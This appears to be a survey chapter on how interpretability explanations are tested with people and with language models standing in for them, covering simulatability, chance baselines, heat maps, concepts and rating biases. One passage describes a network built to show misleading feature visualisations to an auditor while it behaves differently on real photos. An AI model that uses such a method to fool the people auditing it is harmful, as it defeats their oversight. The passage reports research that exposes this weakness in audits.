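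*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines counterfactual simulation as a task in which a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for a changed input. For example, she learns why the network refused someone with an income of 3 and two moves, and then predicts what it would have done if there had been only one move. Doshi-Velez and Kim used the term for a harder task, in which the person names a change that would produce a different output. In this example, either one move fewer or an income of 4 would be correct.

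In forward simulation, where people predict a model's output, an explanation can give away the answer. For example, someone who reads "she has moved too often" can tell that the network rejected her without learning how many moves are too many. Researchers can avoid this by showing explanations while people learn about the model and removing them for the test.

Baer and colleagues took another approach, using explanations that show where to look but not what the answer is. Their 200 participants saw wavy line charts and predicted whether an AI would assign each to class A or B. There was no real AI. The researchers had added a peak to every chart in class A and a valley to every one in class B, among random peaks and valleys of about the same size. A heat map highlighted the part of the chart that mattered, but people still had to work out that a peak there meant A. They practised on 20 charts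 with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it. Because the researchers knew where they had added the peak or valley, they could also shift the heat map by a set amount and measure how much a less faithful explanation hurt people's predictions.

When two answers are equally common, someone who guesses is right half the time on average. But on a test of 20 charts, a guesser gets between 6 and 14 right about 96% of the time, so a participant who gets 14 right, or 70%, may have understood nothing. Researchers can learn more from the average of a large group than from one person's score.

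Tests of feature names often use two choices as well. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators read a description of a sparse autoencoder feature and two similar texts, and chose the text that activated the feature. They were right for 43.67 of 50 features on average (87%) with the best method's descriptions. Someone who knew the answer for 75% of the features and guessed the rest would score about the same. The test measures whether people recognise what activates a feature, not whether they know what the model does with it.

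### Why a high score may mean nothing

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. A reader who knows the subject ignores the explanations and always gives the right answer. Her answers match the model's on 90 of 100 questions, so she appears to understand the model very well, though she knows nothing about it. Another reader has learned from the explanations some of the mistakes the model tends to make. The last column shows what each reader would score if half of the questions were ones the model gets wrong.

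| Reader | Matches on the model's 90 right answers | Matches on its 10 wrong answers | Score | Score on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the right answer | 90 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| Has learned some of the model's habits | 87 | 6 | 93% | 78% |

The two readers' scores differ by 3 points on the ordinary test and by 28 points on the balanced test. Testing only the model's errors wouldn't work, because a reader who always predicted the wrong answer would score 100%.

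A balanced test still needs a comparison with people who get no explanation. Someone who has trouble with the same questions as the model will make some of the same mistakes, and can score above 50% without any help. Baer and colleagues could compare their results with chance because nobody knows anything about invented charts in advance, but people have some prior knowledge of most tasks. *Evaluating Explainable AI* measured how well people predicted the model first without explanations and then with them. This takes fewer people than two separate groups, but some of the improvement may come from practice.

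Labels can also let people answer from prior knowledge. In *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations, people see four possible predictions for a photo, each with its explanation, and choose the correct one. If they can see the labels "dog", "bus", "chair" and "apple", they can choose by looking only at the photo. The developers therefore took steps to remove this effect. Comparing four explanations also reduces confirmation bias, because people who see only one tend to accept it.

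*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends testing whether people can use an explanation by having them find the cause of a model's error, with and without the explanation, and propose a fix. It warns that the choice of participants can change the result, because an explanation that is clear to interpretability researchers may be unclear to doctors, and vice versa.

### How rarely researchers test people

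Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract that suggested a test with people. The researchers read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested an explanation method on people, or 0.7% of the 18,254 papers.

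The true share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for words such as "human" or "user" just before words such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback". "Study" and "participants" weren't on the list, so it would have missed a test that the abstract described only as "a user study with 60 participants", or one described only in the main text. The search also left out workshop papers, reviews and papers in languages other than English. Earlier surveys, which covered far fewer papers, mostly found higher rates. One survey of 300 papers from leading conferences found that about one in five had tested users, and another found tests in 8 of 25 papers, though a third survey found none in 23.

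Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would leave the share at only 7%. What they found in the 128 papers may be more worrying than the percentage, because it doesn't depend on the search terms. Thirteen of the papers didn't report how many people took part, some relied on only two or three experts, and many asked participants whether they found the method explainable, which measures whether they liked it.

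### Language models in place of people

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models in their place, as in the scoring of neuron descriptions. Intruder detection, the odd-one-out test that Bushnaq and colleagues used on their subcomponents, doesn't require a description. Paulo and Belrose had people pick the odd one out of five texts for 56 sparse autoencoder features. The participants were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The features that were easy for people were mostly easy for a language model too, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

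This is good evidence that a language model can replace people in this task. But the task measures only whether the texts have something recognisable in common. A feature that responds to a single word would probably pass easily, whether or not the model uses it for anything.

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models for the harder test of predicting another model. The models to be predicted were text classifiers, including one that sorts short biographies by profession. A language model, called the simulator, first reads a description of the task and, in some versions, the concepts that matter most for each class. It may then see examples with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts behind each one. Finally, it predicts the classifier's answers for new texts that come without explanations. The score is the share of its predictions that match the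 classifier's answers.

The researchers could run 24,560 combinations of settings for about $7, which would be impractical with people. Concepts from non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first, and those from sparse autoencoders tied for second. Concepts from PCA and SVD did worse than no explanation. Explanations made no clear difference when the simulator had the real class names, and helped only when the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". The researchers acknowledged that they had no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

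*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the experiment with other simulators and found a similar ranking, but also two serious problems. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts by design, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 after seeing only the task description and class names, with no examples or explanation. Even a simulator that matches every correct prediction has to match 40% of the errors to reach 0.7, since 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. The simulators were apparently making many of the same mistakes as the classifier on their own.

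Explanations added little when the simulator could already tell the classes apart from the text. For one set of medical professions, SVD explained "dentist" with a concept containing words such as "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", which counted against the class. A sparse autoencoder's concept contained "Dentistry" and "teeth" and counted in favour. A person would surely find the second more helpful, but the average score for this set was 0.712 with either method. Telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most with emotions such as anger and annoyance, which are hard to tell apart from the text alone.

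Hiding the class names caused the other problem. The researchers invented a fake method whose only concept for each class is the name of that class. Its explanations contain no information about how the classifier works, but from them the simulator can learn that Class_0 means "surgeon" and then sort the biographies itself. This fake method beat every real one. Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve this, because a word such as "scalpel" also reveals the class. The researchers recommend including the fake method in such tests as a control, and using more texts that the classifier gets wrong.

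The result also depends on which language model makes the predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had two language models predict a third model's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, before and after reading its explanations. The explanations raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger predictor's by about 15. When the altered questions included extra facts, the stronger predictor was already right 63% of the time without an explanation, compared with 41% for the weaker one. This left it less room to improve, so a study that uses a strong predictor could greatly underestimate how useful an explanation is.

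### When the rankings agree with people's

If researchers only want to know which of two explanations is better, a language model can stand in for people without matching their scores, as long as it ranks the explanations in the same order. Suppose people correctly predict a model's behavior 60% of the time with explanation A and 64% with B, while the language model scores 80% and 82%. Its scores are 20 and 18 points too high, but B still ranks first. If people scored 60% and 61%, the same errors would give 80% and 79%, and A would wrongly rank first. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) shows that the order stays the same whenever the two errors differ by less than people's scores do. Large differences between very different kinds of explanation are therefore the easiest to reproduce.

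In a November 2026 test, 14 language models were given adapted versions of five earlier studies with people. The studies covered improving a model, learning from one, deciding when to rely on its advice, following its recommendations after being refused a loan, and choosing films. The average rank correlation between the language models' results and the human results was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

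That figure is encouraging but less reliable than it looks. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random ranking of three conditions would reach a correlation of 0.5 or more half the time. In the study on improving a model, two of the Claude models scored −0.5. The researchers also excluded a text-classification task from the average because the language models did it so well unaided that explanations could hardly help. They expect their method to complement tests with people, not replace them.

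Language models may be more lenient than people when they stand in for study participants. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who did the same tasks with an AI agent. The simulated users were more cooperative, complained less when things went wrong and often gave the agent better ratings. The tasks didn't involve explanations, but the same leniency could lead language models to overrate how clear an explanation is.

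### Measures that disagree with one another

Measures that don't involve human participants would roughly agree if they all captured how understandable a model's features are. Chiaburu and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on 27 combinations of sparse autoencoder, image model and dataset. They compared standard measures, such as reconstruction and sparsity, with a description score like the one for neurons, adapted from text to images.

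Only three pairs of measures were strongly correlated, and two of these correlations went in the opposite direction from what theory predicts. The description score did not correlate strongly with any other measure. It was highest, at 0.43, for an autoencoder that had one of the lowest scores for monosemanticity, which measures whether a feature responds to similar images. Another autoencoder reconstructed 95% of the variance but had a description score of only 0.02.

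The researchers checked only one of these measures, the description score, against people, and the check was small. Sixteen people did the describing and predicting in place of the language model for two features. Over 14 images, their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The measures disagree, so they can't all be right, but this check is too small to show that the description score is right.

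Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used existing human labels instead of a new user study. For each concept labelled in a collection of photos, such as a striped belly, they found the small group of features that best matched the labels. They then edited photos so that only one concept changed, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off as they should. If adding a concept makes its features active in 60 more photos out of 100, and removing a concept makes its features active in 30 fewer, the score is 0.6 − (−0.3) = 0.9.

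Both of these measures clearly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, but several common measures didn't. Monosemanticity scores were nearly the same with and without training, and a measure of how well an autoencoder preserves similarities between images was higher without training. The two new measures sometimes gave conflicting results. Larger autoencoders of one type had features that matched the bird labels better but responded less reliably to the edited photos, which suggests that some of the matches were coincidences. The method can only identify concepts that somebody has labelled, so it can't show whether people would understand the other features.

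### When a stand-in is acceptable

A language model standing in for human readers is most useful for choosing what to test on people. A team with 40 ways of describing features could use the model to drop the clearly worst ones, then give the best five to human readers. This is reasonable if somebody has compared the language model with people on the same kind of task, as Paulo and Belrose did for intruder detection, and if the differences between the descriptions are large. The team should also check that the ranking holds with several language models, and that the explanations work better than both no explanation and one that only names the answer.

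Measuring small differences between similar methods requires testing with people, as does any claim about what a particular group understands. Ordinary customers have less knowledge and patience than a language model, so a phone company that wants to know whether they can follow its explanations has to ask them to predict some decisions.

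## What people understood in experiments

Most experiments with people have used image classifiers, many of them now old. The simplest experiments test whether someone who has seen a few pictures that activate a unit can tell which other pictures will activate it.

### What activates a unit

Feature visualisation is a popular way to show what a unit responds to. A program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to make the unit as active as possible. The resulting synthetic image may show something like a swirl of dog faces. A simpler way is to collect the real photos that activate the unit most.

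In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared how well synthetic images and real photos helped people predict what activates units in the image model InceptionV1. Ten people looked at reference images for a unit, then picked which of two new photos activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with real photos. Without any reference images, they did little better than guessing. Since a guess is right half the time, 82% and 92% are the scores people would get if they knew the answer in 64% and 84% of the trials and guessed in the rest.

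In a second experiment with 23 people, those who had worked with image networks did not do noticeably better than those who hadn't. Units that looked especially clear to researchers were only slightly easier than random ones, and that gap could be due to chance. However, Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could by pairing one of the photos that activate the unit most with one of those that activate it least, so the scores are close to an upper limit.

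Supporters of synthetic images expected them to show more precisely than photos what a unit responds to. If a unit detects dogs' eyes, the photos that activate it will nearly all contain whole dog faces, while a synthetic image might show only eyes. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 323 crowd workers. In each trial, people saw two copies of a photo, with a square covering a different part of each, and had to choose which copy activated the unit more.

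Participants were right 60% of the time without reference images, presumably because covering the main object usually matters more than covering the background. Reference images helped a little, but synthetic ones had no special advantage. Accuracy was 67 or 68% with synthetic images and 66 to 67% with real photos, a mixture of the two, or photos blurred everywhere except the important part.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) suggest a possible reason in *Don't trust your eyes*. They found that ordinary networks process synthetic images along largely different paths from real photos, so a synthetic image may not show what a unit does with a photo. They also built a network in which one unit responds to feathers in photos, but feature visualisation of that unit produces a doughnut. A small added classifier detects whether the input is a real photo and switches the unit between the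 two behaviours. When the researchers did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points. A firm could in principle deceive an auditor this way, though Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether anyone will.

### Newer networks and harder photos

Larger networks might be easier to read, since they have more room to give each feature its own unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by repeating the two-photo task on nine models. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowd workers judged 767 units.

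With real photos as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. They did slightly worse on the newest designs than on InceptionV1, the oldest. This seems to conflict with Cammarata's finding that neurons became much clearer when he retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture. But his estimate covers only the last layer of one network and relies on his own judgement, whereas in the 2023 experiment strangers judged units sampled from many layers. The same two-photo task could test his retrained network.

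The 80% also depended on using extreme photos. The researchers repeated the test on two models with less extreme pairs, in which the strongly activating photo activated the unit more than about 99% of photos do. People's accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. Units that had been easy in the original test weren't reliably easy in the harder one.

This is a reason to be cautious about any label written from only a unit's strongest examples. People may know what activates the unit most but be unable to say how it behaves on inputs that activate it a little less. The same caution applies to Choi and colleagues' neuron descriptions.

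The researchers estimate that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units this way would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, or about $3.60 per unit. These experiments are from 2023 or earlier, and none involved a language model.

### Recognising a concept

Newer studies have tested concepts that may combine many units and that a program extracts from the activations. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the concepts in their image network, which has sparse autoencoders built into it. Thirty-eight volunteers looked at the ten photos that activated each concept most, with the relevant pixels highlighted, and rated how interpretable it was on a five-point scale. They rated the autoencoders' concepts far higher than single channels of a similar network without autoencoders.

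To test whether the highlighting helped, the researchers showed some volunteers the same photos without it. Highlighting raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. One concept, an upward-facing curve, gained 2.5 points, presumably because a curve shared by ten photos of different objects is hard to notice without highlighting.

The average gain may overstate the effect of highlighting, because the reported comparison covers concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without it, and scores picked for being low tend to rise on a second measurement anyway. The volunteers were also split into ten groups, so only about four people rated each version of a concept. The ratings also don't show whether the meanings people thought they saw were correct.

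*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose visual properties for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation program find them in photos. It then builds a concept activation vector from the network's activations for those regions. In a test with right and wrong answers, 58 people saw a photo with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates, each illustrated with examples.

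| Method | Right concept chosen | Concepts people called recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72% | 70% |
| ACE (clusters of photo segments) | 58% | 50% |
| MCD (concepts with several dimensions) | 34% | 62% |

A single random choice would be right 20% of the time, but people could choose up to three candidates. If any match counted, always choosing three at random would score 60%. The comparison between methods is therefore more informative than the scores. People said they recognised MCD's concepts at least as often as ACE's, but they matched MCD's correctly much less often, which is another reason to distrust ratings.

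ConEx's advantage may come partly from the other AI models it uses. If a segmentation program cuts out beaks, people will recognise beaks, whether or not the classifier relies on them. Elisha and colleagues tested the classifier's reliance on the concepts separately, by hiding parts of photos, and ConEx did well on that test too. But the test with people covered only recognition, so it doesn't show that they could predict what the classifier would do with a new photo.

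### Predicting the model's answers

The largest experiment on prediction tested heat maps, which highlight the parts of a photo that mattered to the model but don't name any concepts. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people for three tasks in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In each of three rounds, participants saw five photos with the model's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new photos without heat maps. One control group saw maps unrelated to the model, to check whether any extra picture would make people pay more attention.

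In the first task, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart. In the third, it often confused two kinds of fox. For the dogs and the foxes, half of the photos shown were ones the model had misclassified, so people couldn't do well just by naming the animal. The table shows how often people correctly predicted the model's answer in the last round, with two of the six kinds of heat map.

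| Task | No heat map | Unrelated map | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 63% | 61% | 84% | 78% |
| Leaves | 79% | 80% | 82% | 86% |
| Foxes | 59% | 49% | 54% | 61% |

"What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand" tested whether six kinds of heat map, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, helped people predict the classifier's answers on new images. The heat maps helped a lot when the task was to tell huskies from wolves, because they showed that the classifier relied on snow in the background. Some kinds also helped when the task was to classify leaves, but none clearly helped when it was to tell two species of fox apart.

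Colin and colleagues think the reason is that a heat map shows where to look but not what to look for. If the map highlights a fox's ears, people still don't know whether the model responds to the ears' size, shape or colour. Consistent with this, heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Three tasks are too few to establish this pattern, but the explanation is plausible.

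More faithful heat maps were not more useful to people. On the tasks where heat maps helped, some of the kinds that scored best on a standard faithfulness measure were among the least useful. This may partly reflect flaws in the measure, which is how far the model's score drops when the highlighted pixels are deleted, but even a perfectly faithful map of the fox's ears would leave people with the same question.

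In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) takes this as a reason to move from heat maps to concepts, which can show what the model detects as well as where. That is a sensible reason to try concepts, but it isn't evidence that they work. Colin and colleagues mention an earlier study that tested concept explanations using artificial images and models with known biases. People shown these explanations, or altered images that changed the model's answer, were no better at finding the biases than people given no explanation.

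### Believing a wrong answer

An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *HIVE* reports 19 studies with 50 people each. They covered heat maps and models that compare parts of a new photo with patches of training photos, called prototypes. When people saw one prediction about a bird with its explanation, they believed 66 to 76% of the correct predictions and 54 to 67% of the wrong ones, depending on the method.

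In the test with four possible predictions and no class names, guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM heat maps, people found the right answer 71% of the time when the model had classified the bird correctly, but only 26% of the time when it had not. The heat maps therefore helped people when they could have relied on the model anyway, but hardly helped them catch its mistakes.

Prototypes did worse than Grad-CAM on the correctly classified birds, at 55% for one model and 34% for another, ProtoTree. One problem is that an explanation such as "this wing looks like that wing" is of little use to someone who can't see the resemblance. Participants' ratings of how well a prototype matched part of a photo had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores.

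Some researchers consider these tests unfair to prototypes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the tests hide the strength of each match and separate the prototypes by class, although many such models don't work that way. Colin and colleagues have nearly the opposite complaint, that simplifying an explanation for a test removes complexity that real users would face. ProtoTree takes up to ten steps to reach an answer, but participants judged only the last two because people in a pilot study found the full version overwhelming.

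These objections make the ranking of the methods uncertain, but they don't explain why people believed most of the wrong predictions with all four methods, including the heat maps. Participants also valued explanations that hadn't helped them much. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

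### Doctors and blackjack players

A concept bottleneck lets people correct the model, which heat maps and prototypes don't. Furby and colleagues tested what a group of medical experts and a group of ordinary card players did with this ability.

The 12 experts were doctors, consultants or trainees with experience in dermatology. Each looked at ten photos and decided whether each one showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A model gave its answer and scores for concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". The experts could change any score with a slider and see whether the model's answer changed. The model classified 70% of these photos correctly.

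Seven of the 12 experts used the sliders. They made 93 changes across 32 of the 120 diagnoses, and only 14 of the changes altered the model's answer. The experts' diagnosis matched the model's original answer in 66% of the cases where they used the sliders and in 82% of the others. Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders brought the experts' trust closer to the model's true accuracy, and that experts who didn't use the sliders trusted the model too much.

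Another explanation is that experts used the sliders when they already doubted the model. Agreeing with the model 66% of the time also doesn't show that they knew which 70% of its answers were right. Experts who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, about the same as the others at 78.0%. All 12 experts saw the model's answers and concept scores, so the study can't show whether either helped.

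The blackjack study was larger and had better controls. Its 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games, and a model suggested moves in all but the first. Half had a model that chose the best move 99% of the time, and half had one that did so 81% of the time. Within each half, some saw only the suggested move, some also saw concepts such as the total value of their cards, and some could change the concept scores as well. A fourth group had sliders and heat maps.

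Seeing the concepts seemed to help. With the better model, people who saw the concepts chose the best move 91% of the time, compared with 85% for those who saw only the suggestion. With the worse model, the figures were 81% and 78%. The overall difference had a p-value of 0.042 in a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, so this is fairly weak evidence.

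Being able to change the concepts did not clearly help (p = 0.27). With the better model, people who had sliders did somewhat worse, at 83 to 87%, than those who only saw the concepts. Each group had about 13 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

People's moves matched the model's in 87% of the cases where they used the sliders and in 77% of the others. This difference may not mean that the sliders brought people closer to the model, because the 87% counts a match with either the model's original suggestion or one it gave after a change, which allowed more chances to match. Counting only the original suggestion, the figure is also 77%. Someone could adjust the scores until the model suggested the move she already wanted, and this would count as agreement.

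Furby and colleagues warn that the sliders can lead people to trust a model too much, since agreement with the model rose without a clear gain in accuracy. The way they counted matches makes the rise hard to interpret, but the warning is reasonable for people who don't know the task well. A novice at blackjack may have little besides the model to rely on, whereas the dermatologists could treat it as a second opinion.

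Participants' ratings show little about what they understood. People who had the better model and no explanations rated the quality of its explanations at 0.74 out of 1. The groups that got explanations gave ratings between 0.74 and 0.78.

### Why perfect corrections are a poor guide

In most of Furby and colleagues' tests, people's changes made the concept scores more accurate but did not improve the model's answers, and sometimes made them worse. The main exception was the worse blackjack model, which had more mistakes to correct. By contrast, Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models became much more accurate when a program corrected the concepts.

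Furby and colleagues suggest that people and models rely on different concepts. If a doctor corrects "plaque" but the model gives it little weight, the diagnosis won't change. A simpler explanation is that people often weren't trying to correct anything. The researchers classified 160 of the 243 changes in blackjack as adjustments, such as moving a score partway or changing it repeatedly, rather than plain corrections. Someone who sets a score to a false value to see what happens will temporarily make the model worse, even if she learns something.

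People can improve a model by editing it when they have information that it lacks. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier system that recommended documents based on a list of the user's interests. Users who edited the list got recommendations that were 20 to 47% more accurate. In another study, people removed misleading concepts from a model after the data had changed. Their removals worked better than removing concepts at random and almost as well as retraining.

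Being able to interact with a model doesn't by itself make people more accurate. In a third study that Furby and colleagues describe, people labelled images with a model's help. They were right 73.6% of the time when the model's predictions were fixed, and 72.7% of the time when they could direct it to particular parts of the image.

### How many concepts people can use

In studies with people, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that explanations with more than 32 concepts were much less useful in practice. Existing methods often use hundreds or thousands. Furby and colleagues took this into account by putting their skin model's 22 concepts in a scrolling list, so that people saw only some of them at first.

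The limit applies to how many concepts a person sees at one time, so a model may contain more. A model with 33,000 concepts, such as Steerling-8B, could show only the ten that contributed most to an answer. But this makes the explanation less complete, and the reader can't tell how much the missing concepts would have changed it. Koh and colleagues' bird model uses 112 concepts for each species, so a full explanation of one answer would be well over the limit.

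### Four grandmasters and a chess program

In all these experiments, people tried to understand what a model was doing. In 2023, Schut and colleagues tested whether people could also learn something new from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays it better than any person.

The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They kept the directions that another network could learn from examples and that seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. None of these concepts had a name or a written description. The researchers only collected positions in which each concept was important.

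Four leading grandmasters first chose moves in some of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in the same positions and finally chose moves in new positions that involved the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first.

This is the most direct evidence that people can learn an unfamiliar concept from a network's activations, but it comes from only four people. There was no comparison group that studied ordinary strong moves instead, so practice or a general feel for AlphaZero's style could explain some of the improvement. The participants were also among the few people in the world who could make sense of such moves without an explanation, and a beginner would probably learn nothing from the same positions.

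Chess also suits this kind of teaching because AlphaZero is so strong that following it is nearly always right, and a grandmaster can check a move by working out what comes next. The dermatologists used a model that was wrong on about three in ten photos, and they had no way to check its answers during the test.

### Summaries and weights without human readers

The main experiments on written summaries and on readable parts of weights tested AI readers rather than people. These include the audits with natural language autoencoders and the tests of pieces from VPD and ROTATE.

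People have done some simpler tests of descriptions, such as choosing which of two texts activates a sparse autoencoder feature. That is much easier than reading several sentences about an activation, some of them false, and deciding what the model will do next. In *HIVE*, people believed most wrong predictions that came with a heat map or a few image patches, and a fluent paragraph may well be more persuasive than either.

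An experiment like Colin and colleagues' would suit these methods. While learning how a language model behaves, one group could read summaries of its activations, another could read summaries taken from unrelated prompts, and a third could see only the model's answers. All three groups would then predict the model's answers to new prompts without seeing any summaries. To test explanations of the weights, participants could predict what happens when a researcher removes one part, such as the subcomponent for emoticons.
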